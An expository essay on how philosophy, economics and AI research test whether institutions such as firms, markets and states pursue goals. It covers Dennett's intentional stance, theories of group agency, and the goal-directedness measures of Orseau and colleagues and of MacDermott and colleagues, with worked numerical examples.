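# Testing whether firms, markets and states pursue goals

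## What it means to test an institution for goals

People often say that a company wants profit, a market seeks the right price, or a state pursues its interests. Philosophy, economics, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organizations) and AI research each offer tests of whether such descriptions are true, or at least useful. "Institution" here means a firm, a market, a state or a decision-making body considered as a single system. An institution is goal-directed to the degree that an outcome it tends to bring about explains what it does. Some writers hold that corporations and states are already a kind of misaligned AI, a claim that also depends on whether they pursue goals at all.

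Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that people usually mean a sentence like "country A wants X" as an approximation, which can still help them predict events. But it is surprisingly hard to say what would show such an approximation to be wrong.

The claim that an airline dropped a route "because it wants more profit" cannot be refuted until someone specifies which profit it refers to, over what period, and which alternatives the airline had. Without those details, a defender can explain away a year's loss as an investment in later profit, or a gift to charity as advertising. Once they are specified, a more profitable plan that the airline could have carried out but did not is evidence against the claim.

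Markets raise the same difficulty. Economists call a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" the available information. Fama (1970), who did much to establish the idea, conceded that this definition is too general to test. He explained in an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that nobody can tell whether a price is right without a model of what it should be, including how much extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Any test of the market therefore also tests the model, and a failure may be due to either. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem.

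For states, the classic statement is the political scientist Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which analysed the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Penn State World Campus course notes *The Essence of Decision (Allison 1971)*, treating a government as one rational decision-maker means assuming that it has one set of goals, one set of perceived options and a single estimate of each option's consequences. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992) shows that few predictions follow from this model. If the single actor is also fully informed, it should never be surprised, and its preferences should not run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). A state that broke either rule would count against the model. But the model does not predict which policy the state will choose, which is what students of foreign policy care about.

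### A stone, a thermostat and a chess program

Some further distinctions are easier to see in simple objects. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a falling stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays a board game.

A thrown stone is a device, meaning that a rule from inputs to outputs describes it without mentioning a goal. Newton's laws give its path directly. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. The stone also doesn't compensate for interference, so if a ledge catches it halfway down, it stays on the ledge.

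A thermostat, together with its heater and room, compensates for interference. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops, then climbs back. The whole is therefore an optimizing system, meaning that it moves from many starting points to a small set of outcomes and returns there after a disturbance, whether or not any part of it represents a goal. But the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, heat" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the setting", so neither description has much advantage over the other. The thermostat also has no model of what its switching does. If an electrician wires it to a cooler by mistake, it will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder still.

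A chess program that searches through possible continuations is an agent because it acts on a representation of its circumstances to reach a goal, and would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a new rule made checkmate a loss for the side that delivers it. Once given this rule, the program would avoid the positions it used to aim for.

Orseau and colleagues use the word "agent" more loosely, for any system that one describes by the function it optimizes. Their example is a part of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that can pick strong moves without looking ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of this network than a list of its numerical weights. But a network with frozen weights would presumably keep playing the same moves if the definition of winning changed, so it is not an agent on the stricter definition. Institutions can be ambiguous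 in the same way. Competition may have left a firm with profitable routines but with nothing inside it that would detect when they had stopped being profitable.

### The triviality problem

A test of whether an institution has goals is useful only if some behaviour could fail it. Taken literally, the claim that an institution maximizes something fits any behaviour. Allison argued, in what he called the rationality theorem, that for any pattern of activity an imaginative analyst can write many objective functions that the pattern maximizes (quoted in Wikipedia's *Rationality theorem*). An objective function, or utility function, assigns each outcome a number, higher for better.

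The simplest such function is a constant. If every outcome is worth 5, whatever an institution does is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that the predictions of such a model are never false, but only because they have no content.

Another construction looks more informative. Write *h* for everything that has happened up to some moment and *a* for an action, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if *a* is what the institution in fact does after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

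Suppose a function U gives an institution one point for each decision it actually made. Over 100 decisions the institution scores 100, and any other course of action would have scored less, so it maximizes U perfectly. A central bank that set interest rates by throwing dice would also perfectly maximize a function that rewards exactly the throws that came up. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

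*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the fact that a system maximizes some utility function does not make it goal-directed. The argument is sound, and it applies to a familiar way of writing about institutions. An analyst who infers from a ministry's record what the ministry "must have wanted" may only have written down a utility function that fits the record.

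### Ways to avoid it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of goal-directedness needs some protection against functions tailored to the behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour.

The simplest protection is to specify the goal before looking at the data. An economist who declares in advance that a firm's goal is profit cannot switch to market share if the data don't fit. But the goal has to be defined carefully. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse's goal of eating cheese means eating this piece or any piece, now or later, all of it or only the protein. "Profit" is just as ambiguous. It may mean this quarter's accounting profit or the company's value to its owners over decades, and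 a decision can increase one while reducing the other. A firm that fails the test for one goal may also still be pursuing a different one.

A researcher who does not know a system's goal can search over many candidate goals that leave out the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues do this by defining goals over states of the world. Without this restriction, they note, every system that follows a fixed rule without randomness gets the top score, because some candidate goal rewards exactly the actions it takes. They add that, for this reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would tell us little. But if the researcher leaves out the variable that the system steers by, the score will be misleadingly low. With institutions, it can also be hard to separate actions from outcomes. A law is both something a state does and a result it brings about.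 A market's price is its output and, in the everyday account, also its goal.

A test can instead penalize complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues describe a scheme in which each candidate goal starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a firm chooses among four options every month for ten years. That makes 120 choices at two bits each, so a goal that rewards exactly those choices takes about 240 bits to write down. Predicting every choice gains 240 bits over random guessing, but the penalty for the goal's length cancels that gain. A short goal that predicts most of the choices scores much better. The scheme's weakness is that a goal's length depends on the language used to describe it. "Profit" is a short description only if the rules of accounting are already defined in that language.

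The most demanding remedy is to intervene by changing something in the institution's situation and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only in the conditions where the researcher happened to observe it. Jørgensen and colleagues build a related idea into their definition of a non-trivial agent, which must follow different rules of response in at least two contexts. Acting differently on different information is not enough, so a thermostat that heats at 15 degrees and switches off at 22 does not qualify, because it follows the same rule throughout. Interventions are hard to carry out in practice. Even MEG, which needs no intervention of this sort, requires a researcher to try out various ways of behaving in the system's environment, and nobody can do that with a national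 economy. Changes in taxes and regulations are often the nearest thing to an experiment, and researchers can use simulations in place of other experiments.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Testing an institution for a goal involves four separate questions: whether the goal fits the institution's behaviour, whether it predicts that behaviour better than a rival description does, whether it belongs to the institution or to its members, and how strongly the institution pursues it.

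If a shop adds 40 per cent to the wholesale price of everything, its prices fit a habit and may also fit profit maximization. If demand collapses and the shop keeps the same markup, habit is the better description. A test's baseline is the alternative it compares the goal against (in some tests, the outcome that would have occurred without optimization), and the choice of baseline can determine the result. MacDermott and colleagues use random choice as their baseline, while Orseau and colleagues use devices. The shop's prices are far from random, so profit maximization could score well on MEG even if a fixed markup rule describes the prices better.

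A good prediction also doesn't reveal whose goal it is. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with the actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. The actor picks the actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave as if they did. Conversely, all the members of a cabinet may want peace while the cabinet drifts into war. Bendor and Hammond warn that such a failure doesn't prove the members' goals conflict, because people with identical goals still have to coordinate, and they can easily get in each other's way when each sees a different part of the situation.

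Strength of pursuit is perhaps the hardest to measure, because it is difficult to separate from ability. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese. It cannot move, so it would behave the same way without the craving. A small country that cannot affect the world price of oil is in a similar position, however much its government cares about the price. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the goal is absent. One remedy, which they credit to Everitt and colleagues, is to measure first what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. Size also distorts the score. The maximum possible MEG rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so a large state could outscore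 a small firm for that reason alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such problems that goal-directedness has no objective measure, because a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and another model might give a different score. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own definition relative. But a relative score isn't arbitrary, because once researchers have declared the goal, the variables and the baseline, the behaviour can still prove them wrong. The tests differ mainly in what they require researchers to declare.

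| Test | Data it needs | Baseline | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance: predict a group as if it had beliefs and desires | The group's situation, its information and its later acts | Prediction from the members one by one, or from the group's written rules | Better predictions, or equally good ones from much less information |
| Goal against habit, including MEG | A sequence of situations and the action taken in each | Random choice, or the best rule from inputs to outputs | The goal gives the observed actions a higher probability than the baseline does |
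| Weak axiom of profit maximization (WAPM) | Prices and quantities of a firm's inputs and outputs over several periods | The chance that arbitrary choices would pass | At each period's prices, no plan from another period would have earned more |
| Controlled variable | A record of the variable, the disturbances and the institution's responses | How far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbances | The variable moves much less, and the institution's own actions are the reason |
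| Viable system model, a cybernetic scheme of the functions an organization needs | The organization's structure and lines of communication | Organizations that lack one of the functions | All the functions are present, and organizations without them cope worse |
| Changed consequences | Behaviour before and after an intervention on what actions lead to | The old rule of behaviour, carried on unchanged | The rule changes in the direction that the goal predicts |
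| Closed route | Firms' arrangements before and after a tax or regulatory change | Similar firms that the change does not affect | Firms reach the same outcome by another route |
| Optimization power | The possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and the outcome reached | The outcome without optimization, for example from random trading | Only a small share of possible outcomes is as good or better, and a smaller share than at the baseline |
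| Coherence | Members' votes and the group's decisions on connected issues | The members' own judgments | The group's decisions contain no contradictions or cycles |
| Unitary actor | A state's decisions, with the aims and information of its departments | Bargaining among officials, or organizational routine | One set of beliefs and preferences predicts the decisions better |

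## Whether a group can be predicted as if it had beliefs and desires

An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that a system has beliefs and desires, works out what the system should rationally do given them, and checks whether it does. This requires no price data or experiment. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) presents the stance as one of three strategies for prediction.

In the physical stance, the observer works from what a thing is made of and from the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot that stays on the burner too long. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone pumps the clock full of liquid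 helium. Where even the design stance is impractical, Dennett turns to the intentional stance, which has four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to credit the system with believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted source. The observer also attributes basic desires to the system, which for people include survival, food and comfort, and a desire for whatever it believes is the best means to those ends. The observer starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and revises downward as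 events require. An institution has no basic desires that come from biology, so an analyst has to take its desires from a charter, a statute or an economic theory, and may choose badly.

The predictions are often coarse. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, so the stance narrows the options even when it can't identify the exact move. Dennett concedes that it won't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but it may support a confident forecast that the trader will not buy utilities today.

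Dennett gives the example of a lectern that is said to believe it stands at the centre of the civilized world and to want above all to remain there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett disqualifies it because everyone already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Claims about institutions can fail in the same way. If a committee has not met for six years, the claim that it "wants to preserve the status quo" predicts another year without a meeting, but anyone could predict the same from the committee's record alone.

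A thermostat is a slightly better case, though still a poor one. It would regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a float and a valve, so its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature. Dennett imagines giving it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. As it gains such abilities, there are fewer other jobs it could do without reorganization, and its beliefs become more specific. By that standard, a company that studies its sales, hires engineers and changes suppliers is a much stronger case than a rule that ties price to cost.

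Dennett insists that the intentional stance succeeds or fails objectively. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street, including the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in the same way, they have missed something real. In a second story, a woman learns by telephone that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating such things as how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away. The stance therefore counts as successful when it predicts equally well from far less information.

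### Patterns that survive errors

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) describes more exactly what the Martians would miss. The example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending the rule takes far fewer. If random errors spoil some dots, the sender can transmit the rule and a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has found that description. Martínez and a co-author have since derived a formal criterion in the same tradition from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data given another.

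A rule that gets many dots wrong can still shorten the description of a picture. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90. If a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, listing all 225 this way would take about 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to record the whole picture. But the most efficient code for scattered errors needs only about 730. The rule stops shortening the description only when half the dots are wrong. A profit hypothesis could therefore be wrong about one yes-or-no decision in four and still describe a real pattern in a company's record.

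The same data can also contain two real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. Both make money. Dennett then imagines two interpreters of one person who agree on most predictions but disagree about a very important one. He argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found the person's real beliefs.

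Two analysts could both predict a company's decisions well for years, one by describing it as seeking profit and the other as seeking size. If the company then sells a large loss-making division, the second analyst can reasonably treat the sale as noise. But both analysts have to state in advance how much noise they allow for, or no decision could count against either of them.

A real pattern in a system's behavior need not match anything represented inside the system. Dennett points to regularities that persist because they are good design. Birds' wings, for example, conform to principles of aerodynamics that no bird represents. So a firm that runs on routines that survived competition could be easy to predict from the intentional stance without being an agent in the stricter sense.

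### From persons to organizations

Dennett's criterion does not mention brains, so it is easy to extend to organizations. If being a believer consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, and some organizations are predictable in this way, then those organizations have beliefs. Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, defends this conclusion with everyday cases. Suppose the price of petrol rises. Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that people are less likely to buy them when fuel is expensive. A rational company with that desire and belief would discount the vehicles, so an observer predicts that Ford will do so.

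Another of Tollefsen's cases is a navy that fires on ships during a blockade. Its published rules of engagement require it, under certain conditions, to fire at anyone it believes has hostile intent, and Tollefsen takes these rules to embody the navy's rational point of view. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because an observer who has read the rules can predict the gunfire from them alone, much as one can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting.

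Tollefsen asks for more than predictability. According to *Interpreting Organizations*, a rational point of view is one from which an agent deliberates and a locus of authority and responsibility. *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002) adds that social scientists have good reason to accept group-level explanations.

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, also draws on Dennett. It treats a group as an agent if the group forms representations of its environment, has goals, and acts on the goals according to the representations. List explains in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that many statements about what groups think do not imply that the group is an agent. "Climate scientists believe that humans are changing the climate" describes what he calls an aggregate attitude, which summarizes individual opinions by some rule, such as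 taking the majority's view. A common attitude is one that all the members hold and are aware of sharing. Only a corporate attitude, which the group holds as an agent in its own right, implies that there is a group agent.

### Pettit's robot and the bond market

Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, uses a small robot to introduce what would show that a group has corporate attitudes. The robot is on a table strewn with bottles. Whenever a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls to it and sets it upright. When all the bottles are standing, it does nothing. It sometimes fails, for instance when the lights are off or when a bottle is so close to the edge that lifting it knocks it to the floor. The robot also reacts to a photograph of a fallen bottle, which suggests that it responds to how things appear to it and so has something like a representation.

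Pettit's essay *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* uses a similar kitchen robot to argue that the pattern must be robust, meaning that the system must keep pursuing its purpose through changes both in its situation and within itself. Elsewhere, Pettit explains the first requirement by saying that the robot must adjust to bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions. A spring-loaded arm that lifts whatever lies at one fixed spot might match the robot's record for a day, but it would fail as soon as someone moved the bottle. A robot with a worn wheel would meet the second requirement if it corrected its course and still reached the bottle.

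Pettit classes the bond market as a network of traders, not an agent, though people often say that it punishes governments that borrow too much. Robustness alone doesn't quite explain this classification, because the yield on a government's bonds (the return that investors demand) may well rise after it announces heavy borrowing, whichever government it is and whichever traders are working that day.

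The market does not seem to have a purpose that explains more than the traders' own purposes do. Each trader sells to avoid a loss, and together these sales raise the yield. If the government ignores the yield and keeps borrowing, the market does not try to stop it in some other way, such as by campaigning in parliament. An organization that wanted lower deficits might well do so.

Pettit also distinguishes corporations from markets by their structure. A corporation has a decision-making structure that governs how it would revise its judgments in response to new evidence and act on them, and a market has none. Critics object that a corporation, like a market, is only a web of contracts. Pettit answers that animals and trees are both made of cells, yet animals are agents and trees are not. The critics' conclusion therefore doesn't follow, but an observer still has to find out whether a particular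 company's structure works as Pettit describes.

### Groups that make commitments

Pettit also claims that we recognize group agents only through interpersonal engagement. On this view, we deal with the group as a party that can make commitments, and we hold it to them.

Commitment depends on the difference between reporting an attitude and avowing it. People who report their own intentions, as they might report a neighbour's, can excuse a failure to act by saying that they changed their minds or that they misread the evidence about what they intended. People who avow an intention can still say that they changed their minds, but not that they misread the evidence, because they were making up their minds rather than describing them. People who promise to act can use neither excuse.

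Companies declare their intentions and make promises through their spokespersons. If the proper officers sign a loan agreement, shareholders cannot later claim that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended. The officers form the company's intention by signing, because its members have authorized them to speak for it and are prepared to act on what they say.

Whether one can negotiate with a group cleanly separates companies from markets. A finance minister can agree a repayment schedule with a bank and hold the bank to it, but nobody can sign for the bond market. However, negotiation is too strict a requirement for concluding that a group pursues a goal. Suppose customs officers follow a smuggling ring for years without communicating with it. The ring moves its shipments when they close a port and replaces a courier within a week of an arrest. This gives the officers good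 evidence that the ring pursues a goal, long before anyone negotiates with it.

The criterion can also be too permissive. A shell company may enter binding contracts through a lawyer who signs whatever the owner sends, and its commitments then reveal only the owner's purposes. Pettit sets deception aside for simplicity, but observers of real companies have to consider it. A company's commitments are better evidence when it later keeps them to its own disadvantage.

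Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how a group agent could begin. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as one body, but it is hard to see how they could do this without already being an agent. Perhaps they take the first step as individuals. For example, the founders of a company can each sign its articles separately, before the company makes any decisions.

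### A company, a market and a state

A company might take out a ten-year loan and still be making payments in the eighth year, after everyone who approved the loan has left. The beliefs of the original staff would no longer predict the payments, but an observer could predict every one correctly by assuming that the company knows about its debt and wants to keep its good credit. Complete turnover is about as large an internal change as a company can undergo, so a prediction that still works after it looks like it has the robustness that Pettit requires.

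A company's record of regular payments could reflect a goal or just a standing order at the bank. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the routine breaks down. If the bank fails and new staff find another way to pay, an observer has some reason to credit the company with a goal. But the goals were probably the chief executives' own if each new one takes the company in a different direction.

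Markets can look as if they have beliefs. List describes the Iowa presidential election market, in which a bet on a candidate pays one dollar if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning will pay up to 60 cents for the bet, so the price can be read as the market's degree of belief. These beliefs also tend to be consistent. If a bet on victory cost 60 cents and a bet against it cost 30, anyone could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar, and the opportunity should disappear as traders exploit it.

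List nevertheless treats the price as an aggregate attitude and its consistency as a by-product of the traders' incentives. The market also has no evident desire about the election and takes no further action based on its belief, so there is no action to predict in the fourth step of the stance.

In states, commitments may be easier to find than stable goals. A new government normally inherits its predecessor's debts and treaties, so other parties can deal with the state as one body even when its officials change. Scholars of international relations sometimes model whole states as agents with objectives and beliefs. List notes that game-theoretic models of the Cold War do this. But voters may replace a government to change what the state pursues, and its ministries may act on different information. An analyst therefore has to say which goals they expect to survive an election.

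### Fictions, members and group minds

Many people regard all talk of a group's beliefs and desires as a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of saying that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, believes interest rates ought to remain low. On the fictionalist view, this statement is metaphorical and strictly false. The article replies that people hold organizations responsible, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, which seems to presuppose that organizations really have intentions. The reply is weak because maritime law lets claimants sue ships, which nobody thinks have intentions.

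A better reply, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that explanatory power is at least initial evidence of truth, even though false theories sometimes explain a good deal. The article adds that one can reject the view that talk of group beliefs is only metaphorical without believing in a group mind. The dispute matters less for prediction than it seems to. If attributing beliefs and desires to the Federal Reserve forecasts its decisions better than other methods do, those decisions contain a pattern that needs explaining, even if the beliefs and desires are fictions.

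The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that statements about groups are often true, but argues that they are about the members. He takes "we built a boat" to mean that there was one event of building a boat, and that each of us, and nobody else, was an agent of it. The sentence does not refer to the group as an additional agent. Corporations need a longer analysis, because an officer's signature can bind people who did nothing. Ludwig explains this by the roles and rules people accept, which make an authorized person's act count as the company's.

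A similar doubt applies to prediction. Someone who predicts that the car ahead will stop at a red light is predicting what its driver will do, and the prediction about Ford may likewise be about Ford's executives.

One reply is that facts about a company's members may determine everything it does and still be a poor basis for forecasting it. The observer can predict the eighth year's loan payment without knowing who works in the accounts department or what they want. Ludwig could answer that the observer still assumes that whoever holds the job will follow its rules. That seems right, but the two sides then agree about what will happen and disagree only about what exists. Their forecasts are more likely to differ when a group's decision departs from its members' own views, as can happen when members vote on connected questions.

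Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, examines the argument that group minds exist because a compelling theory of social events cannot do without them. Roth points out that the theory would have to be better than its rivals, and good enough to overcome the strong intuition that only individuals have minds. Some theories in physics have no serious alternative, but social scientists have many explanations that appeal only to individuals. For example, if a charismatic leader controls a group, the leader's mind explains what the group does, as a puppeteer's mind explains a puppet's movements.

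Roth finds a different defence in Pettit's work, based on what a group's members need. A political party may have to choose between following its members' current views and keeping its policies consistent. If the members want the party to achieve its goals, they need it to be consistent. This argument doesn't depend on the success of any social theory, though Roth warns that people can deceive themselves about what they are doing together. The members' need for consistency also doesn't show that the party is consistent.

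Someone who denies that groups have minds can still claim that attributing a goal to a group helps predict what it does. But the goal would have to predict better than the alternatives, and the intentional stance does not specify any. Dennett compares it with listing every dot in a pattern and with calculating the physics of every particle, but almost any description of a company is shorter than a list of its employees' movements. A stronger alternative to the forecast about Ford would be the rule that carmakers discount whatever is selling slowly, which predicts the same discount without mentioning what Ford believes.

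The stance also doesn't specify how to score its predictions. Dennett's discussion of bets suggests a way, and he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others. But a few successful forecasts don't show how well the stance predicts overall. An analyst might use it to forecast twenty of a carmaker's pricing decisions and get fifteen right, when the rule "do the same as last year" would have got sixteen. To make the stance a test, the analyst would have to fix the goal, the rival rule and the scoring method before seeing the decisions.

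## Whether a goal describes behaviour better than a habit does

Two measures from AI research quantify the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues calculate whether goals or rules better predict a system's recorded behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues use MEG to compare a goal's predictions with chance. A firm that runs on habit can get very different results from the two comparisons.

Both measures use surprise. If a hypothesis gives an action probability p, the surprise of that action is −ln p, measured in nats. A certain action has a surprise of 0 nats, an action with an even chance has 0.69, and an action with a one-in-a-hundred chance has 4.6. The total surprise of a record is the sum over its actions, and the hypothesis with the lower total predicts better. If its total is 3 nats lower, it makes the record about 20 times as probable as the other hypothesis does.

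### Goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues treat a system as something that receives an input and returns an output at each step. They assemble a collection of rules from inputs to outputs and a collection of goal-seekers. Each member gives the recorded outputs some probability, and the weighted average over the members is the probability for the collection. Call these averages M_d for the rules (devices) and M_g for the goal-seekers (agents). If the two collections start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

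P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averaging keeps either side from winning just because it includes more possibilities. For almost any record, one of the trillions of rules will fit, but that rule gets only a tiny share of the weight.

A goal gives probabilities for actions only when combined with an assumption about how competently the agent pursues it. Orseau and colleagues assume that a goal-seeker takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, they average over all its values from 0 to 1. A company that usually pursues profit but sometimes blunders can therefore still count as an agent.

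They tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter moves a triangle around. The candidate goals were the four balloons. The rules could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each situation, there are about 280 trillion different rules.

| What the triangle did | Surprise under the rules (nats) | Surprise under the goals (nats) |
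|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal; 30.3 if the goal may change |

For the circling triangle, the gap of 19.5 nats puts the odds at hundreds of millions to one in favour of a rule. Guessing each move at random would have given a loss of only 34.7 nats, so treating the balloons as goals predicted the moves worse than chance. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the odds are more than 900 to one in favour of a goal. The triangle that took the long way round still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led it there.

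Orseau and colleagues remark that one might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they did not include that goal among the candidates. Their test showed only that rules described the triangle's behaviour better than four possible goals, each of them a balloon. Similarly, an economist who tests a hospital for profit-seeking and finds that routine predicts its behaviour better has not ruled out that it seeks prestige.

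The formula gives the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device. Yet guessing would have produced a surprise of 138.6 nats, less than either the collection of rules or the collection of goals did. The formula divides all the probability between rules and goals, so one comes out ahead even when both predict worse than guessing. Anyone who applies it to an institution should therefore report the surprises as well as the final probability.

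### Leaders who change the goal

The last row of the table matters most for institutions. Under a model with one fixed goal, the triangle that changed goals looks like a device, by a margin of almost 28 nats. Under a model that allows the goal to change, the triangle looks like an agent, by an even larger margin. Similarly, an analyst who assumes a single goal could conclude that a ministry runs on routine when it spent ten years pursuing one aim and then ten pursuing another.

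Orseau and colleagues allow the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A change then adds about ln(t + 1) nats to the description of the behaviour, plus the logarithm of the number of candidate goals. Suppose a government makes one decision a month among four options, there are four candidate goals, and a new prime minister takes over after 48 months. The change adds about 5.3 nats. If the new goal picks out the right option every time, each decision takes 1.4 fewer nats to describe than it would by guessing, so four months of consistent decisions are enough to offset the change.

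If the supposed goal changes every month or two, stating each new goal adds more to the description than it removes, and the analyst is again inventing a motive for each decision.

### A goal against chance

MEG needs no list of rules. Write π for the system's actual way of choosing, which AI researchers call its policy. For a goal with utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n) ) ].

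The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options in each, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The policies π* are models of how something with the goal U might behave. For each achievable level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and competence. They then keep whichever of these policies best predicts the real behaviour.

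For a single decision, the model policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures competence. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the choice of the best option approaches certainty.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model has β = ln 2, which gives the cheese a weight of 2 and the other direction a weight of 1/2, so the probability of going towards the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The model's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

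A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, but leave this out for simplicity.

They also computed MEG for simulated agents crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agents' moves became more random. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, even though the agents still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. Similarly, a firm may score low for profit during a boom, when nearly any plan makes money, even if its managers are trying hard to make a profit.

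### A firm that always books in the same country

Suppose a firm can book each sale in country A or country B. Tax is lower in A for 80 per cent of the sales and lower in B for the rest. The firm books every sale in A.

A firm that always books its sales in A gets the lower tax 80 per cent of the time, so the low-tax goal predicts its bookings 0.19 nats per booking better than chance, the same score as the mouse. A second firm checks the rates before each sale and tries to book where tax is lower, but errs one time in five, so it also scores 0.19. The habit "always book in A" predicts the first firm's bookings with certainty, which is 0.69 nats per booking better than chance, but you can't tell this from the firm's MEG.

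The method of Orseau and colleagues separates the firms. In an example with 100 sales, low tax is the only candidate goal, and the rules can respond to which country is cheaper. For the firm that always books in A, the record has a probability of 1/81 × 1/21 under the rules, or 7.4 nats of surprise. Under the goal, its probability is 1/101 divided by the number of ways to choose 80 sales out of 100, or 52.3 nats.

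| Firm | MEG for low tax (nats per booking) | Surprise under the rules, 100 sales | Surprise under the low-tax goal, 100 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always books in A | 0.19 | 7.4 | 52.3 |
| Seeks low tax, errs one time in five | 0.19 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Seeks low tax, never errs | 0.69 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

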